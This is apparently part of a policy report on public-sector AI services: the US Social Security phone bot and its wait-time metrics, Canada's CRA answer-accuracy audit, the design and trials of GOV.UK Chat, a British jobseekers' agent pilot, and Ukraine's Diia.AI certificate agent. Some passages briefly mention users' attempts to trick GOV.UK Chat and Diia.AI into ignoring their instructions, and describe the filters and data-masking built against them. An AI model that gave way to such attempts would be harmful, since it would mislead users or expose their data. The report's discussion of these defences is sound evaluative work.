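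If *s* is the share of answered callers who stayed on hold, and everyone else counts as zero, then:

average speed of answer = *s* × 64.5 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = 13.3

This gives *s* ≈ 0.21, so about one caller in five waited on hold for over an hour, while the other four were called back and brought the average down to 13 minutes. The calculation is slightly simplified because it counts callbacks as zero wait, whereas the published average includes any time callers held before accepting a callback. The figures for the whole year follow the same pattern. Employees answered 9.3 million callers who had held and called back 23.8 million, so 28% had held, for an average of 59 minutes. Multiplying that share by 59 minutes gives an overall average of 16.6 minutes, close to the published 15.9.

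People who chose a callback waited 108.6 minutes for it on average. If the agency had counted that time, the year's average would have been about 95 minutes. Callers can do something else while they wait for a callback, so there is a fair case for reporting callback time and hold time separately, but the agency did not do this. In July 2025 it removed both figures from its website. Frank Bisignano, the commissioner, told Congress that such figures were "discouraging" and might put people off calling. When the Social Security Administration (2025) announced the results of the audit, it described the fall in the average speed of answer from 30 minutes to 7 as a fall in "average wait time".

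Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the audit after her own staff tested the line. Over six working days in June 2025, they made more than 50 calls and tried to hold for a person each time. More than half the calls never reached one, and the rest took 102 minutes on average, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). This small sample from a critic of the agency is weaker evidence than the inspector general's figure of 64.5 minutes, but its result is much closer to that figure than to 13.3 minutes. Warren accused Bisignano of lying, while the agency pointed to the auditors' finding that its published metrics were accurate. That finding confirms that the agency calculated its figure correctly, but the figure may still be a poor measure of how long people wait.

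The agency's figures have since improved greatly. The average speed of answer was 5.6 minutes in fiscal year 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). For July 2026 alone, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported 0.6 minutes. Because the system offers callbacks only when the expected wait exceeds five minutes, a figure this low means that either the queue was nearly empty or almost everyone who faced a wait took a callback. The agency could show which by publishing callback times. At a House hearing in June 2026, Bisignano confirmed that callbacks still count as zero and said they generally come within 30 minutes, according to 401(k) Specialist's *Social Security’s Bisignano Reports ‘Record Low’ Wait Times, Yet Lawmakers Say Different*.

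### Calls that end without a person

The agency said in July 2025 that the bot handled nearly 41% of calls. For fiscal year 2025, the inspector general attributed 35 million calls, or 37%, to automation, which includes the menu as well as the bot. Employees handled 33 million, callers abandoned 23 million, and 3 million got a message to call later. The automation figure is probably too high, because until April 2025 the agency counted every automated response, even when one call produced several.

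The automated share also depends on whether it is measured against calls received or callers served. A performance table from the Social Security Administration shows that automation served 13.2 million callers on the national number between October 2025 and April 2026. That is 27% of the calls received but 37% of the callers served. The agency's figure of 40% for fiscal year 2026 may therefore leave out calls that neither staff nor automation handled.

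Automation clearly handles some calls successfully. A caller who needs a letter confirming her benefit can order it at midnight, without waiting or taking up an employee's time. But the agency counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller hangs up before giving a response or completing a task. The client in Philadelphia had asked a question and received a reply, so if that client then gave up, the call probably counted as served. The opposite error is also possible, because a call counts as abandoned when a caller on hold finds the answer online and hangs up.

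In fiscal year 2025, 87% of callers who answered the agency's post-call survey said that it had resolved their issue on the first contact, but only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey. Callers served by the bot could leave feedback on the agency's website on their own initiative. The agency could learn more about whether the bot resolved their issues by checking how many of them called again about the same matter within a week, or by texting them a single question the next day.

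### Reaching a person who can help

Nobody at the agency checks the bot's answer before the caller hears it. Employees review transcripts after the call, which may improve later answers but does not help that caller. For callers, human oversight mainly means being able to reach someone who can recognise and correct a misunderstanding.

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote part of Alaska, had closed her old bank account and needed to give the SSA her new details. She told AARP that she could not reach a person on the national number or at her local office, and that a callback she had requested never came. The website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. Her payments were on hold, and the nearest office she could visit was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's office eventually got the problem solved, but most callers can't count on such help.

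The agency has a good case that more people now get through. In March 2025, 29% of callers who wanted an employee got a message to call later, and by October 2026 the agency had gone six months without any such messages. On the national number, employees served 22.9 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, up from 16.3 million in the same months two years earlier. At local offices, employees served 11.8 million callers, down from 14.7 million. Across both, employees served about 12% more callers, and automation accounted for roughly three quarters of the total increase in callers served. The comparison is rough because the agency's figures for automated calls in 2024 do not match the audit's.

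It is also unclear how much of the shorter wait came from the bot. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, when the agency began moving about 1,000 local office employees a day to the national number. It had already fallen from nearly 30 minutes in January, even as the number of phone staff shrank. But the number of callers served had also dropped by almost a third since January, from about 7.1 million to 4.9 million a month. The auditors credited the new platform and the staff moves together and did not estimate the bot's effect.

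The agency lost about 7,500 employees, or 13%, between January 2025 and January 2026. Romig and O'Connor (2026), of the left-leaning think tank the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, argue in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* that shortening phone waits harmed other work. They also say that reassigned staff received only a few hours of training before taking calls. However, the agency's figures show that average waits in local offices fell from about 30 minutes to 21 over two years, although the number of visitors also fell by 9%. By June 2026 the agency had reassigned about 2,000 employees to direct service, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), and Bisignano dismissed the criticism.

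Advocates who deal with the agency on behalf of disabled and poor claimants say its service has become harder to use. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus (2026) interviewed 52 lawyers and benefits specialists at 32 organisations between July and September 2025. Many said clients got caught in a loop on the new phone system, and they thought the system was hardest on people with psychiatric, cognitive or communication disabilities. The researchers recommend letting callers bypass the bot and reach a traditional menu or a person.

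Most of the interviewees were recruited through national email lists for advocates, and 31 of the 52 came from the regions around Chicago and Philadelphia. People willing to spend an hour on an interview may also have had more to complain about. The interviews therefore show how the phone system fails certain callers, but not how often. They also took place within months of the bot's launch, before some of its improvements.

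*Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates and NOSSCR, reports a later survey on what happens after callers get through. The two groups, which represent claimants' advocates, collected 187 responses in May 2026 from 34 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. More than 70% of respondents usually needed at least three contacts to resolve a client's problem. Respondents often complained that when they called a local office, the system sent them to a different one, where the employee could not act on the case. A respondent from Vermont wrote that waits might be falling but callers were not getting help.

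This sample also leans towards difficult cases, because the advocates chose to respond and people tend to ask an advocate for help after failing on their own. The survey has no earlier round for comparison either. Still, it identifies a problem that doesn't show up in measures of speed, which is that an employee who answers within a minute but cannot open the file or change the decision gives the caller very little human oversight.

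Congress has questioned Bisignano about this, and Warren's request led to an audit that made the hidden waits public. But the published audit may have been incomplete. Romig and O'Connor cite a *Washington Post* report that figures for the total average wait, which ranged from 45 minutes to two hours in 2025, were removed before the inspector general published the audit.

### Are the answers right? A Canadian test

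The inspector general measured wait times and counted calls but did not test whether the bot or employees gave callers correct answers. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested this at the country's tax authority, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA). For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), its auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked the staff who answered up to five general questions. They also checked a representative sample of 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each of three areas.

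| Share of staff answers that were accurate | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' test calls, general questions | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, questions about the caller's own account | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The 17% figure made headlines, but only about a fifth of the calls that CRA staff answer are general. Staff did much better on questions about a caller's own account, such as the status of an application. Some of the general questions in the recordings were easy, such as requests for another office's contact details, which may be why staff scored higher on general questions in the recordings than in the test calls.

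The auditors put six questions, two from each area, to Charlie, the chatbot on the CRA's website. It answered two correctly, while publicly available AI tools answered five. Six questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample of what people ask, two correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 4% to 78%. Charlie was also at a disadvantage because it held only general information about personal income tax, as Auditor General Karen Hogan told a parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca). It followed fixed rules and did not use generative AI, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). That makes it more similar to the SSA's bot than to those AI tools.

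The Canadian audit also shows how a target for speed can distort a service. The CRA once aimed to answer 80% of calls within two minutes, and it met the target partly by blocking many calls before they could join the queue. By 2024–25 the target was 65% within 15 minutes, and the agency achieved 18%. That year it sent 8.6 million calls to its automated system without offering the option of speaking to a person. Punctuality and call length made up 45% of an employee's performance score, while accurate and complete answers made up 9%. The CRA's own reviewers sometimes found wrong answers in recorded calls, but the auditors saw no sign that anyone had then given the callers the correct information.

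In November 2025 the CRA replaced Charlie with a version that uses generative AI. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), the agency said the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before release, but that it could not confirm the figure in real use without reviewing every conversation. A random sample would be enough to estimate it. If 90% of 400 sampled answers were correct, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The SSA already reviews transcripts of calls with its bot and its employees, so it could publish accuracy estimates for both.

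## GOV.UK Chat and the British agent for jobseekers

Britain tested GOV.UK Chat for more than two years before releasing it, whereas New York learned of MyCity's faults from reporters after launching it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and added the chatbot to the government's app in March 2026. It also published estimates of how often the answers were accurate. The government has since piloted an agent for jobseekers, whose mistakes would be harder to find in a trial.

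### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat first searches each question for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and bank cards, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then classifies the request. As the Government Digital Service explains, a greeting, a request for advice and a question about the rules need different responses, and the model picks one from a fixed set. This step also stops harmful or irrelevant questions.

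If official guidance might contain the answer, the software searches about 700,000 passages from roughly 100,000 pages, according to the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Each passage keeps the headings above it, so a sentence about a savings limit stays with the name of the benefit. The search ranks passages by closeness in meaning and by document type, which puts current guidance ahead of older material. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the model writes a partial answer.

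Before the user sees the reply, a second pass through a language model checks its tone and quality and looks for anything that amounts to advice. The system withholds a reply that fails. A reply that accurately repeats an outdated page would probably still get through.

The chatbot takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Many chatbots show each word as the model writes it, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safety checks to do the same. It plans to make that change by March 2027. It will then need a way to check the first sentences before the model has written the rest, or users may read something the full check would have blocked.

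GDS keeps the questions, the answers and the model's responses for 12 months, so an investigator could look up what the chatbot told someone. This may not be possible with America.gov. Users who clear a chat lose their own copy, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025).

### The early pilots, the web pilot and the app trial

The Government Digital Service (GDS) divided its first experiment into five phases. In the first three, only officials used the chatbot, and colleagues from across government tried to make it respond in ways it shouldn't. A dozen users then tried it, and after good results GDS invited 1,000 more. Of the 157 people who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024).

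Experts checked a sample of answers and found them not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the chatbot invented information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The software also failed on some questions because the relevant page was too long for it to process. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A disclaimer has to overcome that trust, which the government earned over years with pages that people wrote and checked.

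GDS then ran two larger trials, one on the web from 2024 and one in the app in October 2025. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes both:

| | Web pilot | App trial |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084, scored by hand | 1,338, all to questions within the chatbot's scope |
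| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Closer study | 99 usability tests, 15 week-long diaries | 12 people observed, 144 asked about answer speed |

In each of the 99 usability tests, a participant worked through five timed tasks. Participants found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, but about as good as the site's ordinary search. Unlike search, it could combine information from several pages, which made it a better starting point for an unfamiliar topic.

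The web pilot also showed that the chatbot sometimes gave no answer because of how a user had phrased a question, so GDS let it ask users to clarify. By the end of the trials, it answered 88% of questions within its scope.

In the app trial, 73% of the 45 survey respondents (33 people) found the chatbot useful and 64% (29 people) were satisfied. Respondents made up about 7% of the trial's users. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be around 13 or 14 percentage points. The scores were almost the same as in the first experiment, although the chatbot's answers had become more accurate since then. The surveys are too small to establish whether users noticed the improvement.

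Participants said the answers helped them decide what to do next, and some said the chatbot had saved them a phone call. They liked being able to check an answer against its source, but GDS's summary gives no figure for how many did. Timed tasks also can't show whether people using the chatbot at home go on to claim the right benefit.

Some participants wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records, which the chatbot does not offer. Readers expressed the same wish in comments under the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the Chat* (2025), a post about the chatbot's future. Better answers would not have helped three of these readers, because one wanted to change a phone number, another wanted to cancel a visa application, and a third could not log in to a childcare account.

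### What 90% accuracy means

GDS's earliest benchmark put accuracy at 76%, and its latest figure is 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers counted as inaccurate deal correctly with part of a question but leave out the rest.

This strict definition probably makes the chatbot look worse than a count of false statements would. But the single figure doesn't show how many answers were false and how many were incomplete. GDS assesses factual accuracy and completeness separately, so it could publish a figure for each. It could also give figures by topic, since a 10% error rate matters more for visas than for opening hours.

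Accuracy also has to be read together with the answer rate. If the 90% applies only to questions that the chatbot answered, the share of questions within its scope that received an accurate answer was:

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79

About one user in five with a suitable question would then get either no answer or an inaccurate one. No answer is usually safer, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

Incomplete answers can do as much harm as false ones. A correct account of Tax-Free Childcare, a government top-up for working parents, could mislead a family on Universal Credit if it left out that they can't have both. *When AI answers the question, what happens to the user journey* (2026), a post on a British government design blog, argues that AI answers tend to leave out such supporting details. It adds that many people do not know what to ask. A teenager who has never heard of T Levels, a vocational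 alternative to A levels, won't ask about them, but a well-designed page might mention them. An accuracy score cannot measure this, because reviewers compare the answer with the question the user asked.

In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that user testing and "independent evaluation" were used to assess the chatbot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The published figures come from GDS, and there seems to be no public report from an outside evaluator. GDS says the chatbot beats popular consumer assistants on questions about government, but its summary gives no scores for those assistants.

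Outside researchers now have a way to make such comparisons. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers that a language model wrote based on 2,781 GOV.UK pages. Each question is written as if by a person of a given age, education, income and level of digital skill. When the researchers put questions to 11 general-purpose models, the quality of the answers varied widely, and the models rarely declined to answer. Running the same questions through GOV.UK Chat could show whether it serves people with poor digital skills as well as it serves others. The test would not reveal errors in the GOV.UK pages, because the expected answers come from them.

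### What volunteers do not show

Staged testing worked well for common problems. GDS found overlong pages, ambiguous questions and misplaced trust while relatively few people depended on the chatbot, and GDS could work on each problem before the next round. But a trial is much less likely to reveal a rare fault.

Suppose a fault affects one question in 10,000, for example because two rules interact in an unusual way for widowed parents who work abroad. The chance that it comes up at least once in *n* questions is:

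1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

A fault that affects one question in 10,000 has about a 93% chance of appearing at least once in the 26,508 questions in the two larger trials. But reviewers examined only 2,422 of the answers. The chance that the fault was among those is about 21%, and a reviewer would still have to recognise it. If the public later asks a million questions a year, the fault will affect about 100 of them. Reviewers could improve the odds of finding it by writing their own questions about unusual cases instead of waiting for a volunteer to ask one.

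GDS counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate answers and reported that its safeguards stopped them all. That is a good result, but the count would not include attacks that nobody noticed. DSIT accepts in its record that no one can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

Volunteers also differ from the people who most need help. Everyone in the app trial used Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, so the trial excluded Android users and probably favoured people who were comfortable with technology. The released app also works on Android phones running version 10 or later, but parts of it are hard to navigate with an external keyboard, according to Computer Weekly. People without a suitable phone can still read the GOV.UK website, but it doesn't have the chatbot yet.

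GDS used the release as a further test, switching the chatbot on in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announcing it on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits, and performance matched the app trial, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The period also included the start of the tax year in April, when many rates and allowances change, which a four-week trial in October could not cover.

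The early users were still largely self-selected. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, and that they had to opt in to use the chatbot. The 7,800 were equivalent to about 1.4% of registered users. By August, designers were working on ways to help people with little or no experience of AI ask their first question, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

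Singapore has also limited what its chatbot can do during testing. Its government began beta testing Chat.Gov.SG in August 2026 and said it would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). Government bodies developed the chatbot with OpenAI. Like GOV.UK Chat, it summarises official pages and cannot decide eligibility or submit applications.

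The Singapore government describes the chatbot's advice in two different ways. The Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service* promises personalised recommendations based on a citizen's circumstances, while SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* tells users to ask the relevant agency for personalised advice. A user could reasonably be unsure how far to rely on a recommendation, and there seem to be no published accuracy figures to help them decide.

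### An agent for jobseekers

In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic, the American company whose Claude models run GOV.UK Chat, to help build and pilot an agent for people looking for work. Anthropic said the agent would give personalised career advice, help people access training, explain what support exists and direct them to the right service. GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, is meant to avoid giving advice. Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside civil servants so that the government could later maintain the system without the company.

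The agent is also meant to remember earlier conversations so that users don't have to start again on each visit. Users are meant to control what it remembers and can opt out at any time. Use of the agent is optional, according to Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool*.

The agent's memory is useful in a search for work that lasts months, but it can preserve mistakes. If the agent wrongly records that a school leaver has no maths qualification, it may keep leaving out apprenticeships that require one. Her control over its memory will help only if she can read the record and realises that it affects the suggestions. She also has no decision to appeal, because no official has refused her anything.

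Designers at GDS have described a careers prototype that works in a similar way. It asks about a person's goals and constraints, then suggests careers and writes a step-by-step plan. Rodger's *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* says the prototype uses data from the National Careers Service, the King's Trust (a youth charity) and O*NET (an American database of occupations). American job descriptions may help match skills, but they are a poor guide to British qualifications. Rodger reports very positive first reactions from people aged 16 to 24, but gives no numbers. One participant liked that the advice seemed completely personal, though this doesn't show that it was accurate.

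The project follows a framework called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials first look for a need and a technology that might meet it, then test a prototype with a limited group, and expand it only if the test succeeds. According to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026), a minister told Parliament that this lets the government test new capabilities before committing significant public money. The government has said that agents could be available nationally from late 2027. Its announcement of the plan, *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, also describes a possible agent that would, after someone moves, update their driving licence, register them with a doctor and change their electoral roll entry.

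The first pilot appears to be over. On 16 March 2026 the minister Ian Murray said it would end soon and that the final report would consider accuracy and value, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The Government Digital Service's page *GOV.UK app* describes the pilot in the past tense and says it involved career choices for people aged 16 to 24. By early December 2026 the government seems to have published neither an evaluation nor a decision to expand the agent.

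According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), DSIT closed several other AI pilots in May 2026, including a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers, partly because widely available products had overtaken some of them. The jobseekers' agent was not among those named.

GDS is still experimenting with agents. In *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, the designer Kowalczyk describes giving an agent a map of government services, in a test environment, so that it can choose which services a person needs and when. GDS is also exploring simple transactions through GOV.UK Chat, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI.

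Evaluating career advice is harder than evaluating answers about rules. Reviewers can check an answer about a tax deadline against the official page, but there is no official answer to whether a particular 17-year-old should choose an apprenticeship or university. GDS could instead offer the agent to a random half of the volunteers, give the others the existing careers service, and compare how many in each group are in work or training a year later. This would take longer than a short pilot, but it would measure what the agent is supposed to achieve.

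### No benchmark fits yet

Before volunteers try an agent, its makers can test it on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined just over 1,300 papers and found no benchmark that met all its criteria for use by a public agency.

According to those criteria, a benchmark should test connected tasks, because a mistake in one step of a public service can spoil the next. The tasks should be realistic, use realistic data, and be either specific to the public sector or subject to the same requirements. The benchmark should also report cost, since one agent can cost many times as much to run as another. It should report fairness too, meaning how results differ between groups of people, because an agent that succeeds for 90% of users overall may still fail most of those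 who write poor English.

Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and just one paper reported both. The researchers found eight benchmarks that tested connected tasks relevant to the public sector. These covered courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits or careers advice.

A language model labelled the papers, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for a sample of 54. The labels often differed on whether the tasks formed a process. The model also identified fewer public-sector benchmarks than the researchers did, so the true number may be higher than eight. But the two sets of labels matched well on cost and fairness, and because only one paper reported both, the main finding is probably right for the papers they searched. The search would have missed unpublished agency tests, such as GDS's collections of questions with ideal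 answers, which were not public when DSIT issued its record.

A benchmark for the jobseekers' agent could follow fictional users from their first question to an application. One might have just left care, another might have a criminal record, and a third might have given the agent information on an earlier visit that is now out of date. GDS could include as many rare cases as it wanted, because the agent's mistakes would not harm real jobseekers.

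## Ukraine's Diia.AI, an agent that issues certificates

Diia.AI, the Ukrainian agent that inspired GDS's interest in simple transactions, has issued official documents since September 2025. It is part of Diia, a government website and app with more than 150 services and nearly 23 million users, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation built the agent with Google, the contractor Kitsoft and the technology company behind Diia. Ukraine opened Diia.AI to website users as a public beta, moving faster than Britain did with GOV.UK Chat. At first the agent could deliver only one service, a certificate of income.

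### From a typed sentence to a document

A tenant who has to show a landlord what she earns can log in to Diia.AI and type "I need an income certificate". The fullest public account of what happens next is Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, an article by the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine that quotes managers at Kitsoft, whose Liquio platform runs Diia's services and stores the steps each one requires. The agent reaches the services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for describing to a language model which services it can call, what information each one needs and what it will return.

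| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The tenant logs in and consents to the interaction | Fixed software |
| Screening | A filter blocks harmful or suspicious requests | A filter of unpublished design |
| Gateway | Diia takes out names, addresses and document numbers | Diia's own software, of unpublished design |
| Interpretation | Google's Gemini model works out which service she wants | Language model |
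| Service call | The agent calls the certificate service in the MCP format | Probably the model, which fills in the call, and fixed software, which sends it |
| Record | Diia fetches her income data from a state register | Fixed software |
| Document | Diia generates the certificate | Fixed software |
| Delivery | Diia puts the certificate in her account and emails her | Fixed software |

The language model therefore chooses the service and writes the conversation, while ordinary software produces the certificate. The income figure appears to go from the register to the document without passing through the model, so the model cannot invent it. The developers did have difficulty with invented content. The abstract of *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a Fwdays talk about building the agent, mentions unpredictable hallucinations and the complexity of old state registers.

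The model can still choose the wrong service or pass on a wrong detail. For certificates that a parent can order for a child, Diia reduces this risk by asking the user to select the person concerned, according to Komersant's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*. The model then doesn't have to infer whom the certificate is for.

As minister of digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov published the article *Diia.AI* at the launch and described AI agents as systems that plan their own actions and carry out every stage autonomously. The system's published design is more limited, with each request leading to one service whose steps programmers fixed in advance. Diia.AI still counts as an agent because it starts the service instead of explaining how to apply. The main reason to trust the certificates is that the model has a limited role in issuing them.

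Users have less reason to trust the agent's advice, because the model writes a new answer each time. Fedorov acknowledged that identical questions may get different answers, as happened with New York's chatbot.

### What the model does not see

Diia.AI "does not have access to raw personal data", according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *A global case study from Google* (2026). Officials and partners have described the mechanism differently. Digital State UA says personal data is completely removed, while Apolitical says it is replaced with neutral placeholders that a government system later matches to the right person. Oleksandr Borniakov, who was acting minister in May 2026, said that software encodes the data before the model receives it and decodes the reply, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*. Placeholders would fit all three descriptions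 reasonably well. For example, a name might be replaced with PERSON_1 before it reaches Google's cloud and restored inside Diia.

This protects users. Google does not receive the tenant's name or tax number with her request, and the ministry says in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) that the model does not store user data. Someone who tricks the model into ignoring its instructions also cannot extract register data that it never had. Borniakov says a very large share of the requests on the website were attempts to break the agent, and his team had to add another layer of protection. The safeguard depends on Diia using the login, not anything typed in the chat, to decide whose record to open.

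The gateway has to recognise personal data before it can remove it. Document numbers follow a pattern, but people also describe themselves in ordinary sentences. A user who writes that she is the only dentist in a named village has identified herself without giving her name. There seem to be no public figures on how often the gateway misses personal data, and no published independent tests.

Personal data is harder to filter out of speech than out of text. In summer 2026 the ministry added a voice mode to the website, using ElevenLabs technology. Users have to enable it in their profile, and Diia saves the conversation, according to the Ukrainian news article *Голосовой помощник в Дія.AI* ("Voice assistant in Diia.AI"). A voice recording can identify the speaker even if she never says her name, and software must turn speech into text before a text filter can work on it. It is unclear whether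 this conversion happens inside Diia or on ElevenLabs' computers.

Hiding data from the model does not make the data correct, and it may remove a chance to catch mistakes, because a model given only a placeholder cannot detect that the tenant's income is a tenth of last year's. The gateway also does not limit what the Ukrainian state can learn from saved chats. Diia still depends on a foreign company's model. Apolitical lists this dependence among the project's open problems, along with reliability at scale and compliance with European rules. The ministry is developing a Ukrainian model, Siaivo, with the telecoms company Kyivstar.

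### How people have used it

In its first two weeks, 20,000 people sent Diia.AI 64,000 messages. On launch day, a quarter of all income certificates ordered through Diia were ordered in the chat. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the agent and it had delivered over 6,000 certificates. That is about three certificates for every 100 users. An early count by Digital State UA gave about the same ratio, with 1,000 documents for 35,000 users. Most users therefore got a generated answer, or tried to break the agent, and never ordered a document.

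On 14 May 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation added Diia.AI to the mobile app with three new services: a residency certificate for adults, another for children, and the payment of traffic fines. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) still described the agent as an open beta. The app version had 3 million users in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). The website version had attracted more than 350,000 users and 2 million messages by June. The ministry plans to add voice to the app by the end of 2026.

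Some official figures conflict. In May, dev.ua reported Borniakov as saying that the website agent had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received over 6 million requests. The certificate figure is almost 60 times the total from two months earlier. It matches the number of users announced in June, so he or the reporter probably confused users with certificates. The figure for requests is three times the ministry's count of messages.

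Apolitical reports user satisfaction above 80% and a projected saving of more than a million hours a year for citizens. The projection presumably includes time saved by the agent's advice and assumes a large increase in use. At the rate of the first six months, about 12,000 certificates a year, each certificate would have to save its owner more than 80 hours to reach a million hours through certificates alone. Apolitical notes that the early figures need confirming as use grows, and that it wrote the case study with help from AI.

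### Copying a record and exercising judgement

An income certificate has one right answer, which is whatever the register holds about that person. Anyone who compares the document with the record should reach the same verdict, and a program could make the comparison for every certificate. If the ministry checked 6,000 certificates against the data the registers held at the time and found no mismatch, it could estimate the error rate with a standard rule for samples without errors:

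upper limit ≈ 3 / 6,000 = 0.05%

The true rate would then very probably be below one certificate in 2,000. An equally precise test of GOV.UK Chat's answers would take more work, because experts have to read them.

But a certificate can accurately copy a wrong record, and a school or benefit office may rely on an old address because the state has certified it. Errors in shared data can do harm even without an agent, as they did when Britain used border records to stop child benefit payments.

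Other services have no record that settles the answer. When a user reports that her home has been damaged, Diia.AI suggests the eRestoration programme and explains how to submit photographs and apply to a commission. The agent leaves it to the commission's members to judge the damage, and two of them could disagree about the same cracked wall without either misreading anything. Whoever reviews their decision therefore has to examine the reasons for it and give the applicant a chance to respond to them.

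Many benefits require both calculation and judgement. Once an agency knows a claimant's income, savings and household, it can calculate the result of a means test. But someone has to decide whether a partner who stays four nights a week lives with her, and the software may receive that judgement only as a ticked box. An agent that copies the box accurately will still make the result look more certain than it is.

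Oksana Ferchuk, who now heads the ministry, plans for Diia to use register data, such as whether someone is a student, to suggest programmes and payments they are entitled to, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). The first such service is due by the end of 2026. A wrong suggestion may lead someone to waste time on an application, but a person whose benefit the app fails to suggest may miss out on it and will have no refusal to appeal. If the model still receives no personal data, Diia's own software will have to do the matching, and officials can at least inspect the rules it uses.

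The e-Governance Academy (2026), an Estonian non-profit that cites Diia.AI as a precedent, advised five regions in Spain and Germany to decide how much to automate based on what is at stake. It recommends fully automating tasks such as scheduling appointments and routing documents, but letting AI only advise on funding, penalties and refusals of service. This usefully supplements the test of whether a question has one right answer, because such a question can still have high stakes. Stopping a payment because a document has expired takes no judgement, yet it can leave a family without rent money. An agency should therefore fully automate a step only if a mistake would be easy to detect and correct.

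### When a certificate is wrong

*Million in a Week* (2026), an article by the small Ukrainian news site razomua.media, reports that the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine publishes the number of users but neither an error rate nor a way to appeal against what the agent produces. Nothing published since May appears to provide either. The ministry says that Diia's AI assistant resolves over 95% of requests without human help, but this figure, like the share of calls handled by the American Social Security bot, does not measure accuracy. It may also not refer to Diia.AI, because a separate program answers Diia's support enquiries and, according to the ministry's head of AI, closed over 90% of them.

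Users can mark a reply as "ineffective" and explain why. Fedorov wrote that the team uses this feedback to improve the agent, which may help later users but does not give the tenant a corrected certificate. The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent chose the wrong document, she can ask again. If the register is wrong, new certificates will repeat the mistake until the body that keeps the register corrects the entry. If Diia's software misread a correct entry, the ministry or its contractor has to fix the software and should look for everyone else who received a faulty certificate.

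The tenant can't easily tell these causes apart, but an investigator with a full log could. An MCP call specifies the service and the details sent to it, so a log could show what the tenant typed, what the agent requested, what the register returned and what the certificate contained. This would be far better evidence than anyone had for the answers New York's chatbot gave. It is unclear whether Diia keeps all four items, and for how long.

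Citizens have better protection with traffic fines because they check the details and decide whether to pay. The agent notifies the driver of the date and amount and provides a payment link. According to Komersant, a driver can also use the chat to appeal against the fine, or to accept responsibility for it if the car is registered to someone else. The citizen therefore provides the human check before payment, which would be lost if the agent paid fines by itself.

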